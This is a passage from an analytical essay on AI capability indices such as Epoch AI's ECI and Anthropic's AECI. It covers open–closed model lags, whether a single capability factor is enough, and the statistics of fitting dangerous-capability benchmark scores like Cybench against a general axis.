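The gap in points can also imply a different lag. Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. An 8-point gap fits a four-month lag only if the best closed score rose by two points a month, twice as fast as it did between those two models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a gap of 7 points and a lag of three months. The increase from 7 to 8 points is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the two estimates use different editions of the ECI, which give o3 scores of 144 and 147 respectively.

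The distance in points is more useful for predicting dangerous-capability scores, because the fitted curve depends on a model's position, not on when another model reached it.

The lag also depends on the date of measurement. If it is measured on the current date, it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Raschka put it 93 days behind, although its score was still 337 and no open-weight model had beaten it. The best closed model at that point was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The lag doesn't measure how long open models will take to reach 368, which nobody will know until one does.

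Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag between open and closed models and predicted that it would reach zero around that date. Doubleword pointed out that the forecast rested on a single benchmark and repeated the analysis on 18. The actual lag on 3 December was three months, which is a good reason not to extrapolate a calibration set of open models to the level of closed ones on the assumption that open models will soon catch up.

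### Who controls the axis

Whoever chooses the benchmarks greatly influences which models look strong, and developers have started to publish their own scales. In the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, a version of the ECI that uses mostly internal benchmarks. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's ECI scores.

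Anthropic uses the AECI to see whether its models are improving faster than before, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up its own development. It fits one straight line to its best models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives the slopes from Anthropic's chart:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
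|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

All three breakpoints indicate faster progress, but the estimated speed-up more than doubles when the break is at Opus 4.6, and the second line is then fitted to very few models. Mythos Preview's position is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it.

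Anthropic considers benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, and writes that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's strengths count for more or less. Its error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These refits show how much the result depends on individual benchmarks, but not whether the whole collection favours the skills that Anthropic works on, because every sample comes from that collection.

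The AECI is particularly weak for comparing Anthropic's models with open ones. If Claude models do unusually well on the internal tests, the only way to detect it is through the few benchmarks that also have scores for other developers' models.

Outsiders can check the method, since it is Epoch AI's, and compare the results with the public index. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports AECI values of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. In September 2026, the public ECI had Opus 5 at 161.6 and Fable 5 less than two points away. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though it covers only two models, both from Anthropic. Anthropic gives little weight to such a small lead, and its system card for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

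Outsiders can't check the internal questions, the scores on them, or whether Anthropic trained its models on similar tasks. A few organisations get to see more. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a non-public supplement with some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, but Anthropic chose what to include.

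Private tests run by outside organizations have a milder version of the same problem. Z.ai can't look for mistakes in PortBench, and nobody outside CAISI can rerun it. If CAISI published the questions, others could check them, but developers could then train on them.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a very different axis for comparing developers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and lower values are better. On OpenAI's main evaluation data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Perplexity has no 100% ceiling, and OpenAI expects it to remain informative as ordinary benchmarks saturate. But it mainly reflects the first stage of training, before a developer teaches the model to reason at length or use tools.

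Developers would also have to agree on a set of texts and on a common unit, because models divide text into tokens differently. Anyone can measure an open-weight model's perplexity on any text, but the public service for a closed model may not provide the token probabilities needed to calculate it.

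## Whether one dimension is enough

Dozens of benchmarks in different subjects go into the ECI, but each model gets only one number. The argument for a single number goes like this:

1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.
2. One common factor accounts for most of this correlation.
3. A model's position on that factor therefore predicts its score on a new test.

The evidence for the two premises comes from existing benchmarks. The conclusion also requires the new test to depend on the same factor, and a dangerous-capability test might not.

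### How strongly benchmarks correlate

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (15 in another part of the analysis). It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Model rankings are therefore almost as consistent across subjects as within one.

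Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight mostly older benchmarks, and every pair correlated positively. In a slightly different set, he found one clear exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. That figure may be based on as few as five models.

The main objection is that later models outperform much earlier ones at nearly everything. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Krakauer contrasts AI models, each designed to improve on earlier ones, with the people who take human intelligence tests, who come from one population.

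In the invented data below, developers improve both coding and chemistry every year, but the two skills are otherwise unrelated. Each cell gives a model's coding score, then its chemistry score.

| Release year | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10%, 10% | 10%, 30% | 30%, 10% | 30%, 30% |
| 2024 | 40%, 40% | 40%, 60% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| 2025 | 70%, 70% | 70%, 90% | 90%, 70% | 90%, 90% |

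Within any one year the correlation is zero, because models that are good and bad at coding do equally well at chemistry. Across all twelve models, each skill has a variance of 700, of which 600 comes from differences between years. The covariance is also 600, so the correlation is 600 / 700, or 0.86. The first principal component explains 93% of the variance, although coding ability does not help predict which of two models from the same year is better at chemistry.

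A straight line fitted to all twelve models predicts a chemistry score of 67% for a model that scores 70% in coding. But the 2025 models average 80% in chemistry whether they score 70% or 90% in coding. One 2025 model scored 70% in coding and 90% in chemistry, so it would seem 23 points better than expected from the line, although it is only 10 points above the average for its year.

Real benchmarks are not this extreme. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard, using 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. When he removed each benchmark's trend over release dates, the first factor's share of the common variance (the variation that the benchmarks share) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. When he kept only one configuration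 per model, the share fell from 90% to 66%.

Kearns made a similar correction for model size. His data covered 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score that parameter count could explain.

Differences between model generations and sizes therefore strengthen the correlation, but a general component remains after correcting for them. The corrections also remove some real progress, since newer and larger models are more capable. The corrected figures are more relevant for comparing a new model with others of about the same age.

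### Comparing components with random data

Even unrelated benchmarks have a largest principal component, because some of them will correlate by chance. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, a comparison with random data, to decide how many components to take seriously:

1. Generate many random tables with as many models and benchmarks as the real one, but no true correlations.
2. Run the component analysis on each and record the size of every component.
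3. Keep a real component only if it is larger than the component of the same rank in nearly all the random tables, typically 95%.

Zhu kept only one component for his 12 standardised benchmarks, which have a total variance of 12. The first component had a variance of 9.53, while 95% of random tables gave 1.79 or less. The second had a variance of 0.91, below the corresponding threshold of 1.57. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the same method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

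But the number of factors depends on the data and on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Kearns kept five for his 19 subtasks. Maimon and colleagues found eight in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), according to Zhu, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. They used a looser rule, keeping components with a variance above 1, and also set a threshold for the total variance explained. They describe their factors as finer-grained skills, such as understanding long documents, that earlier studies had lumped together.

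### The Claude component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a component analysis on the data behind the ECI. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance. Its listed weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it looks like general capability.

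Burnham's figure of half is much lower than the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found, but the two aren't directly comparable because Burnham's collection covers newer and more varied tests.

The second component was only about as large as one would expect from random data. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
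| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected for its general capability. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

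Chance could explain a component of this size, and people can easily find meaning in a pattern after seeing it. The way Burnham filled the gaps may also have strengthened the pattern, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. But the pattern matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

It also fits the opposite patterns that Ho and colleagues found for Claude and Gemini models on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. They consider these weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

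### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham gives two possible reasons why one component accounts for so much. In what he calls the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In what he calls the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers improve them all at about the same time because customers want all of them.

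Existing benchmark scores look almost the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but a test unlike anything in the index would give different results. Suppose the twelve models in the invented example had taken such a test. In the deep world, their scores would rise from 2023 to 2025 along with their coding and chemistry scores. In the contingent world, their scores might stay at 20% throughout if no developer had worked on the skill. Someone who assumed the deep explanation would then greatly overestimate the 2025 models' scores on the test.

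Burnham proposes testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. He also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make such failures look more common than they are.

Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in specialised training data. But they might invest in it even if the training also helped with other tasks, so this isn't conclusive either.

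How well general capability predicts a dangerous capability probably depends largely on the skill. Cyberattack tasks need a lot of ordinary programming, which every large developer works on, so general capability should predict performance on them fairly well in either world. Laboratory work with pathogens may be further from what developers train for, so in the contingent world, a low score there might only mean that the developer had not worked on it.

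### Predicting a left-out benchmark

Leaving out a benchmark and predicting its scores from the rest comes closest to testing the argument's conclusion. Zhu did this for each of four tests of professional work and tool use, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, one at a time. He fitted the prediction on some of the configurations and checked it on the others.

| Predictor | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
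|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |
| First of those factors alone | 11% | 0.95 |

On a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predicting from the three factors instead of the average would reduce the typical error only from 9.5 points to 8.7. This gain was statistically reliable with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result.

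The first factor alone did poorly, even though it accounts for most of the common variance. Zhu had rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret, which probably spread general capability over all three. An axis should therefore summarise the whole set of benchmarks, as the plain average does.

These results support a single axis for tests that resemble those already in the index. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar skills, because the predictors still included tests similar to each one left out. Zhu did not try leaving out all four work-related tests at once, which he notes would have been a stricter check.

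### Alternatives with more than one number

The item response equation can be extended to several abilities. A four-ability Bayesian version of the ECI does this by replacing the single capability with a weighted sum:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the model's four abilities, the a's are how much the benchmark depends on each, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from random guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the equation adds them. The four abilities identified were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent skills, and performance on older question-answering tests.

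The four-ability version was made partly to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and no better than chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse, so no single ordering of the tests by difficulty fits both groups. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version, but some of that gain probably comes from the human results, so it would matter less when comparing only AI models.

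Estimating four numbers per model also takes more data than are available. Only 6% of the score matrix was filled, and repeated fits gave different ability estimates until the equation included two extra assumptions, that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability and that newer models in a family tend to improve. Even then, four of ten runs placed some older models differently. Recent models' scores on the question-answering ability are mostly guesswork, because nobody has run the older question-answering tests on them.

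A simpler option is to keep the single scale and recalculate it for one subject at a time. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in mathematics or software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

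Epoch AI publishes a subject index for models with scores on as few as two benchmarks in the subject, so the estimates can be noisy. Because it also scales every subject index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, the subject indexes can't be used to compare long-run progress in mathematics with progress in software engineering.

The subject indices confirm part of the Claude pattern with more recent models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general ECI. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general ECI. A developer's strengths can evidently change between generations, so a correction for Claude models based on older versions might be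 wrong for new ones.

Kearns compared three ways of summarising the 19 subtasks. A latent-factor model, which treats each score as the result of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error, produced one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. His combined model, which also accounts for model size, had three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%.

His own results suggest that adding model size did not break up the dominant factor. He had also converted the scores to log-odds and corrected them for guessing. When he did this without including size, the factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. On Zhu's data, log-odds had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. How dominant the first factor looks therefore depends partly on the unit used for the scores.

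Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each subtask in turn and estimating abilities from the other 18. He fitted the relationship between these abilities and the left-out scores on the bottom 80% of scores, then used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his combined model, 1.47 for the principal components of observational scaling laws, and 3.56 for size alone.

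The combined model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from a single subtask, on reasoning about sequences of events. This is too little evidence to prefer the combined model, although both methods clearly predicted better than size did.

Another weakness of factor and item response models is that an AI model's position depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by judging what each question demands before any model answers it. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions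 from 63 tasks, on scales from 0 (no demand) to a top level of "5 or more".

A model's ability on each scale then depends on how its success rate falls as the demand rises. This gives a profile of 18 numbers that doesn't depend on which other models took the tests. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model only has 2. The model's surplus on the other three scales doesn't make up for this, as it can in the four-ability version of the ECI.

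A separate program trained on the ratings predicted 15 language models' success on individual questions better than programs that used the questions' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is promising for dangerous-capability tests, since evaluators could rate the questions without publishing them. But the method requires results on individual questions, and the rubrics may leave out a skill that matters for the test. Applying it to dozens of models would also take far more work than looking up their scores on a published index.

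### Whether equal distances are equal gains

Even if one dimension were enough, equal differences along it might not be equal steps in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores alone can't show whether they are on the ECI, because the distances come from the curve chosen to relate capability to scores.

On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% are both gains of one unit. On a straight line, the first gain is about one and a half times as large as the second (23 points against 15). Both curves put the models in the same order. The essay cites a check by Ho and colleagues, in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The scores therefore give no good reason to choose one set of distances between models over the other.

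Choosing a different measure can change the distances even more. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 9 ECI points multiplies a model's time horizon by about four. If three models have time horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, the two gains are equal on the ECI, but the second is four times as large as the first in hours. Neither measure is wrong, and there is no agreed definition of capability that we could use to choose between them.

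Stretching the scale does not change the models' order, so this objection does not apply to ranking models or to measuring the lag in months between open and closed models.

Prediction also still mostly works, provided there are calibration models both above and below the new one. In the first worked example, models A to D were at positions 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the fitted line gave model E, at 3, an expected score of 44%. If we square all the positions and fit a new straight line, the expected score falls to 34%. That is a noticeable change, but the estimate is still between the scores of C (26%) and D (68%), and a more flexible curve would bring the two estimates closer together. A model stronger than all the calibration models has no upper neighbour to limit the error.

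Comparisons of the size of gains are valid only if one accepts the curve behind the scale. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the later step impressed many people less. They suggest that sparse data for the older models may explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller. The essay's answer is that the distances were never guaranteed to match people's impressions.

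The same doubt applies to claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models arrived later that year, as did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are tasks that suit these models. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about one and a half times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from a change in what the index measures, though the steeper slopes are also compatible with a real acceleration.

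## Fitting dangerous-capability scores against the axis

Pimpale and colleagues published enough data to fit a curve of dangerous-capability scores for real models. They ran Cybench on 16 models with the same simple agent, and 13 of them also had an Arena rating, which can serve as the axis.

| Model | Weights | Arena rating | Cybench score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 1106 | 2.5% | 1% |
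| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 1176 | 2.5% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Closed | 1201 | 2.5% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 1247 | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 1248 | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 1256 | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 1258 | 10% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Closed | 1268 | 15% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 1268 | 7.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 1274 | 5% | 9% |
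| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Closed | 1284 | 20% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 1285 | 12.5% | 10% |
| o1-mini | Closed | 1306 | 15% | 13% |

The expected scores come from a least-squares line through the log-odds of the Cybench scores:

logit(expected score) = −2.64 + 1.16 × (rating − 1244) / 100

Each 100 rating points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about 3.2. The line explains 63% of the variation in log-odds.

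### Why the curve is a sigmoid

A straight line fitted to the raw percentages would predict a score of −2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than 100% for a strong enough model. A sigmoid avoids both problems. Ho and colleagues start from a simple picture in which a benchmark score stays at zero while the benchmark is too hard, then rises in a straight line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. They expect the transitions to be gradual, and smoothing the two corners gives roughly a sigmoid.

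A more general version has four parameters:

expected score = L + (U − L) × σ(b × (x − m))

Here x is the model's position. L is the floor, the score of a model with no relevant ability. U is the ceiling, the score no model can exceed. The midpoint m is the position where the expected score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and b is the slope.

The floor, or the score a model would get with no relevant ability, is usually zero on an agent test like Cybench. Random guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test, so Kearns uses a curve with a floor above zero. With four options per question, the floor is 25% and the score at the midpoint is 62.5%. A model that scores 30% has covered only 7% of the distance from floor to ceiling, whereas a curve starting at zero would put it 30% of the way up.

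The ceiling can be below 100% if some tasks are broken, or above 1 if the score isn't a percentage. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, gives human experts a score of 1, and Pimpale and colleagues set its ceiling at 1.67, the estimated maximum score.

The fit can't determine the ceiling if every calibration model scores far below it. No model in the table scored more than 20% on Cybench, so a curve with a ceiling of 60% gives almost the same expected scores for all 13 models as the curve with a ceiling of 100%. At a rating of 1600, however, the first curve gives 54% and the second gives 81%. The ceiling therefore has to come from inspecting the tasks.

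### Confidence bands and prediction intervals

A fitted curve comes with two kinds of uncertainty. A confidence band covers the uncertainty about the curve, that is, about the average score of models at a given position. A prediction interval covers the score of one new model, which will differ from the average even if the curve is exactly right. For a line through log-odds, the half-widths are

confidence band: t × s × √(1/n + d²/S)

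prediction interval: t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here, n is the number of calibration models, s is the typical scatter around the line, d is the distance from the new model's position to the calibration average, and S is the sum of the calibration models' squared distances from that average. The multiplier t depends on n and the confidence level.

For the Cybench data, s is 0.50 and t is 2.2 at the 95% level. At a rating of 1284, the expected score is 10%, with a confidence band from 7% to 14% and a prediction interval from 3% to 27%. A new model with that rating that scored 20% would be outside the band but well inside the interval, so its score would not be unusual.

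With thousands of calibration models, the confidence band would shrink almost to nothing, while the prediction interval would still extend about 2 × s on each side. Judging single models by the confidence band would then flag nearly all of them.

Published charts often show only a confidence band for the trend line. CAISI, for example, shades a 95% Working–Hotelling band around its trend lines of capability over time. This band covers the plausible straight lines for the trend, not the spread of individual models around it, so an ordinary model may fall outside it.

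Part of the scatter comes from the test itself. The Cybench scores are all multiples of 2.5%, or one task in 40. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. In log-odds that is about 0.5, as much as the entire scatter around the line. The real chance error is probably smaller, because a model nearly always solves the easy tasks and fails the hard ones. Running each task several times could still narrow the interval.

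### How well earlier models predict later ones

A curve can fit old models well and still fail on new ones. Pimpale and colleagues tested this when they compared predictors on 38 models. The six benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and the procedure was:

1. Sort the models by release date and divide them into four groups of about equal size.
2. Fit the curve on the first group and predict the scores of the second.
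3. Fit it on the first two groups and predict the third, then on the first three and predict the fourth.
4. For the principal component, leave out the benchmark to be predicted and use only the models available at the time.

This procedure produced the errors of about 7 percentage points for the principal component and 8 for the Arena rating.

They also tested complete forecasts, which start from a release date or an amount of training compute. Most of these use a straight line to predict a capability measure, then a sigmoid to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The errors below are in percentage points and cover only frontier models, meaning those that no model with an earlier date or less compute had beaten.

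| Capability measure in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method that used release date with the principal component performed best. Pimpale and colleagues still chose the Arena rating for their actual forecasts, because almost all public frontier models had one, while many lacked scores on the benchmarks needed for the principal component.

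The ranking of methods is less certain than it looks in the table, because the test included few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. All 38 models were open-weight, so the test could not show whether a curve fitted on open models holds for closed ones.

Some of the underlying scores look wrong too. Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 1% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, against 38% for its predecessor, Qwen2-72B. The scoring program probably failed to recognise the newer model's answers. A scoring mistake like this inflates every method's measured error, and in a dangerous-capability test it would look like a large negative residual.

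### The forecasts for 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the scores of frontier models in January 2026. They assumed the simple agent for the low forecast and the best published tools for the high one.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | 90% expected with simple agent | 90% expected with best tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
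| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 79% with the simple agent in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The high forecast seems to have been somewhat too high, since *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a public result of 80.8% for the same model.

By July 2026, CAISI had measured 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, again with a simple agent. The forecast date for reaching 90% with the best tools was therefore close, but the forecast for a simple agent was about a year and a half too late. The comparison is rough because CAISI used a different agent and token budget from Pimpale and colleagues.

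Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored reasoning models and that progress might be faster than forecast. Leaving out reasoning models is probably the main reason the forecast missed. These models narrowed the gap between simple and elaborate agents because they do some of the work that used to require elaborate tools.

The missed forecast relied on both the sigmoid and a straight line from release date to Arena rating. Either could have failed, so the miss is not direct evidence against the sigmoid. Checking a reported score requires only the sigmoid, because the new model's position on the axis is already known.

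The Cybench forecast is harder to assess. CAISI's July 2026 assessment lists Cybench as a historical benchmark and reports scores on two other cyber tests instead. Cybench is probably too easy for frontier models now, but that doesn't show whether 55% or 66% was right for January. The forecast was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 for reaching 90% with the best tools.

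### Other tests related to harm

A curve for dangerous capabilities is useful only if the scores depend on general capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that results on safety benchmarks often follow general capability. The best-known study of this is *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. A close relationship helps when checking a reported score because it narrows the prediction interval.

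*CyberCertBench* (2026) fits scores on cybersecurity certification questions against the logarithm of model size, with separate trends for easy, medium and hard questions. Larger models generally did better, but the slopes and the gaps between the difficulty groups varied by benchmark. On questions from Cisco's networking exams, scores rose steadily with size in all three groups. The fits are of limited use here because they use model size instead of general capability, and the questions test knowledge instead of the ability to carry out an attack.

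Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression for a different outcome, harmful capability uplift. This is the performance of people who use a model on a harmful task (or a safe stand-in for one), divided by the performance of people without it:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

Evaluators would predict U for a new model from its scores on several public benchmarks, each with its own coefficient. Trials with people take months, so evaluators would run them only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

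The idea is sensible, but there is hardly enough data to fit the regression. With ten benchmarks, it has ten coefficients and an intercept, so it needs uplift trials of well over eleven models. A regression on a single capability axis would have only a slope and an intercept to estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves criticise the existing trials for small samples and missing control groups.

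The sigmoid doesn't suit this outcome either, because U has no natural ceiling. A straight line fit to the logarithm of U would be a better starting point. If people can't do the task at all without AI, U is infinite and can't be used in the regression. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as itself a warning.

### When the axis includes the test

Four of the 15 benchmarks behind CAISI's overall scale in the GLM-5.2 assessment were cyber tests, so using that scale to predict a cyber score is partly circular.

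We can use a simple statistical model to estimate how much this matters. All quantities are in log-odds, and general ability G varies between AI models with a standard deviation of 1. An AI model's cyber result is G + C, where C is its particular strength or weakness in cyber and has a standard deviation of 0.5. An axis without cyber tests measures G and explains 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance in cyber results.

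Now suppose that cyber has one fifth of the weight. The axis becomes

0.8 × G + 0.2 × (G + C) = G + 0.2 × C

This axis explains 87% of the variance, although general ability predicts cyber results no better than before. The fitted slope is 1.04. For a model with average general ability and a cyber strength of 1, the expected cyber result rises by 0.21, so the residual falls from 1 to 0.79.

The typical residual also shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.4, so the specialised model is still about two standard deviations above the curve. An evaluator who compares the model's residual with the typical residual would still notice it, but one who uses a fixed limit in percentage points could miss it. The 87% would also be misleading evidence that general capability predicts cyber skill.

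The remedy is to refit the axis without the cyber tests. CAISI's separate cyber scale is useful as the outcome to predict, but its overall scale still includes the cyber tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to the later Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. If GLM-5.2 is unusually good at cyber tasks, those tests make its overall position slightly too high, so the difference between the two results understates how much it specialises in cyber.

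Ordinary programming tests should stay in the axis, even though programming helps with cyberattacks. The check is meant to find cyber results that general skills, including programming, don't explain. Removing too many tests would also make each model's position less certain.

### Noise in the axis

Errors in the models' positions flatten the fitted line. Suppose the observed position is x = T + e, where T is the true position and e is an error unrelated to T or to the dangerous-capability score y. If the true slope is β, then least squares gives

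fitted slope = cov(x, y) / var(x) = β × var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

The error adds to the variance of x but not to its covariance with y, so the fraction is always less than 1. If the true positions have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have one of 3, the factor is

100 / (100 + 9) = 0.92

An error of 3 points corresponds to a 90% interval about 10 points wide, similar to the one the ECI gives for GPT-4.

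The effect is small here. Suppose the true slope is 0.1 log-odds per point and the expected score at the calibration average is 20%. A model 15 points above the average should score 53%, but the flattened line predicts 50%. A strong model that scored exactly as expected would then appear to be 3 percentage points above expectation.

The flattening is much worse if the calibration models are close together. With a true spread of 4 points and the same error of 3, the factor drops to 16 / 25, or 0.64, and the expected score for the same strong model is only 40%. A calibration set that contains only recent open-weight models could have this problem, so including some weaker models helps.

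Dividing the fitted slope by the factor recovers the true slope, but this doesn't always improve predictions. If a new model comes from the same population as the calibration models and its position is equally uncertain, the flattened line predicts better, because a high observed position is partly luck and the flatter slope allows for that. The corrected slope is better for a model that is known to be much stronger than the calibration set, or whose position is known more precisely.

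### Changing the units

A rising step curve assumes only that the expected score never falls as capability rises. Its fitted scores depend on the order of the models on the axis, not the distances between them. On the Cybench data, the fitted scores are 2.5% for the three lowest-rated models, 5% for the next three, 9% for the next four and 16% for the top three.

A straight line through the log-odds does depend on the spacing. Arena ratings can be converted into the odds of winning a vote against GPT-4o, which are 10^((rating − 1285) / 400). This is just as reasonable a unit, and the order of the models stays the same. Refitting the line on the new axis gives these expected scores:

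| Rating | Axis in rating points | Axis in odds of beating GPT-4o | Rising step curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1284 | 10% | 11% | 16% |
| 1335 | 17% | 27% | At least 16% |
| 1435 | 39% | 91% | At least 16% |

The two lines nearly agree at a rating of 1284, which is within the range of the data, but they differ by 52 percentage points at 1435, which is 129 points above the highest-rated calibration model. The line that uses odds explains slightly more of the variation (71% against 63%), so fit is no reason to prefer the more cautious line.

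The step curve doesn't require a choice of units, but it gives only a lower limit for models stronger than the strongest calibration model. It also needs many models, because otherwise a few unusual scores determine the height of each step. A smooth rising curve with several adjustable bends is a compromise.

### Predicting closed models from open ones

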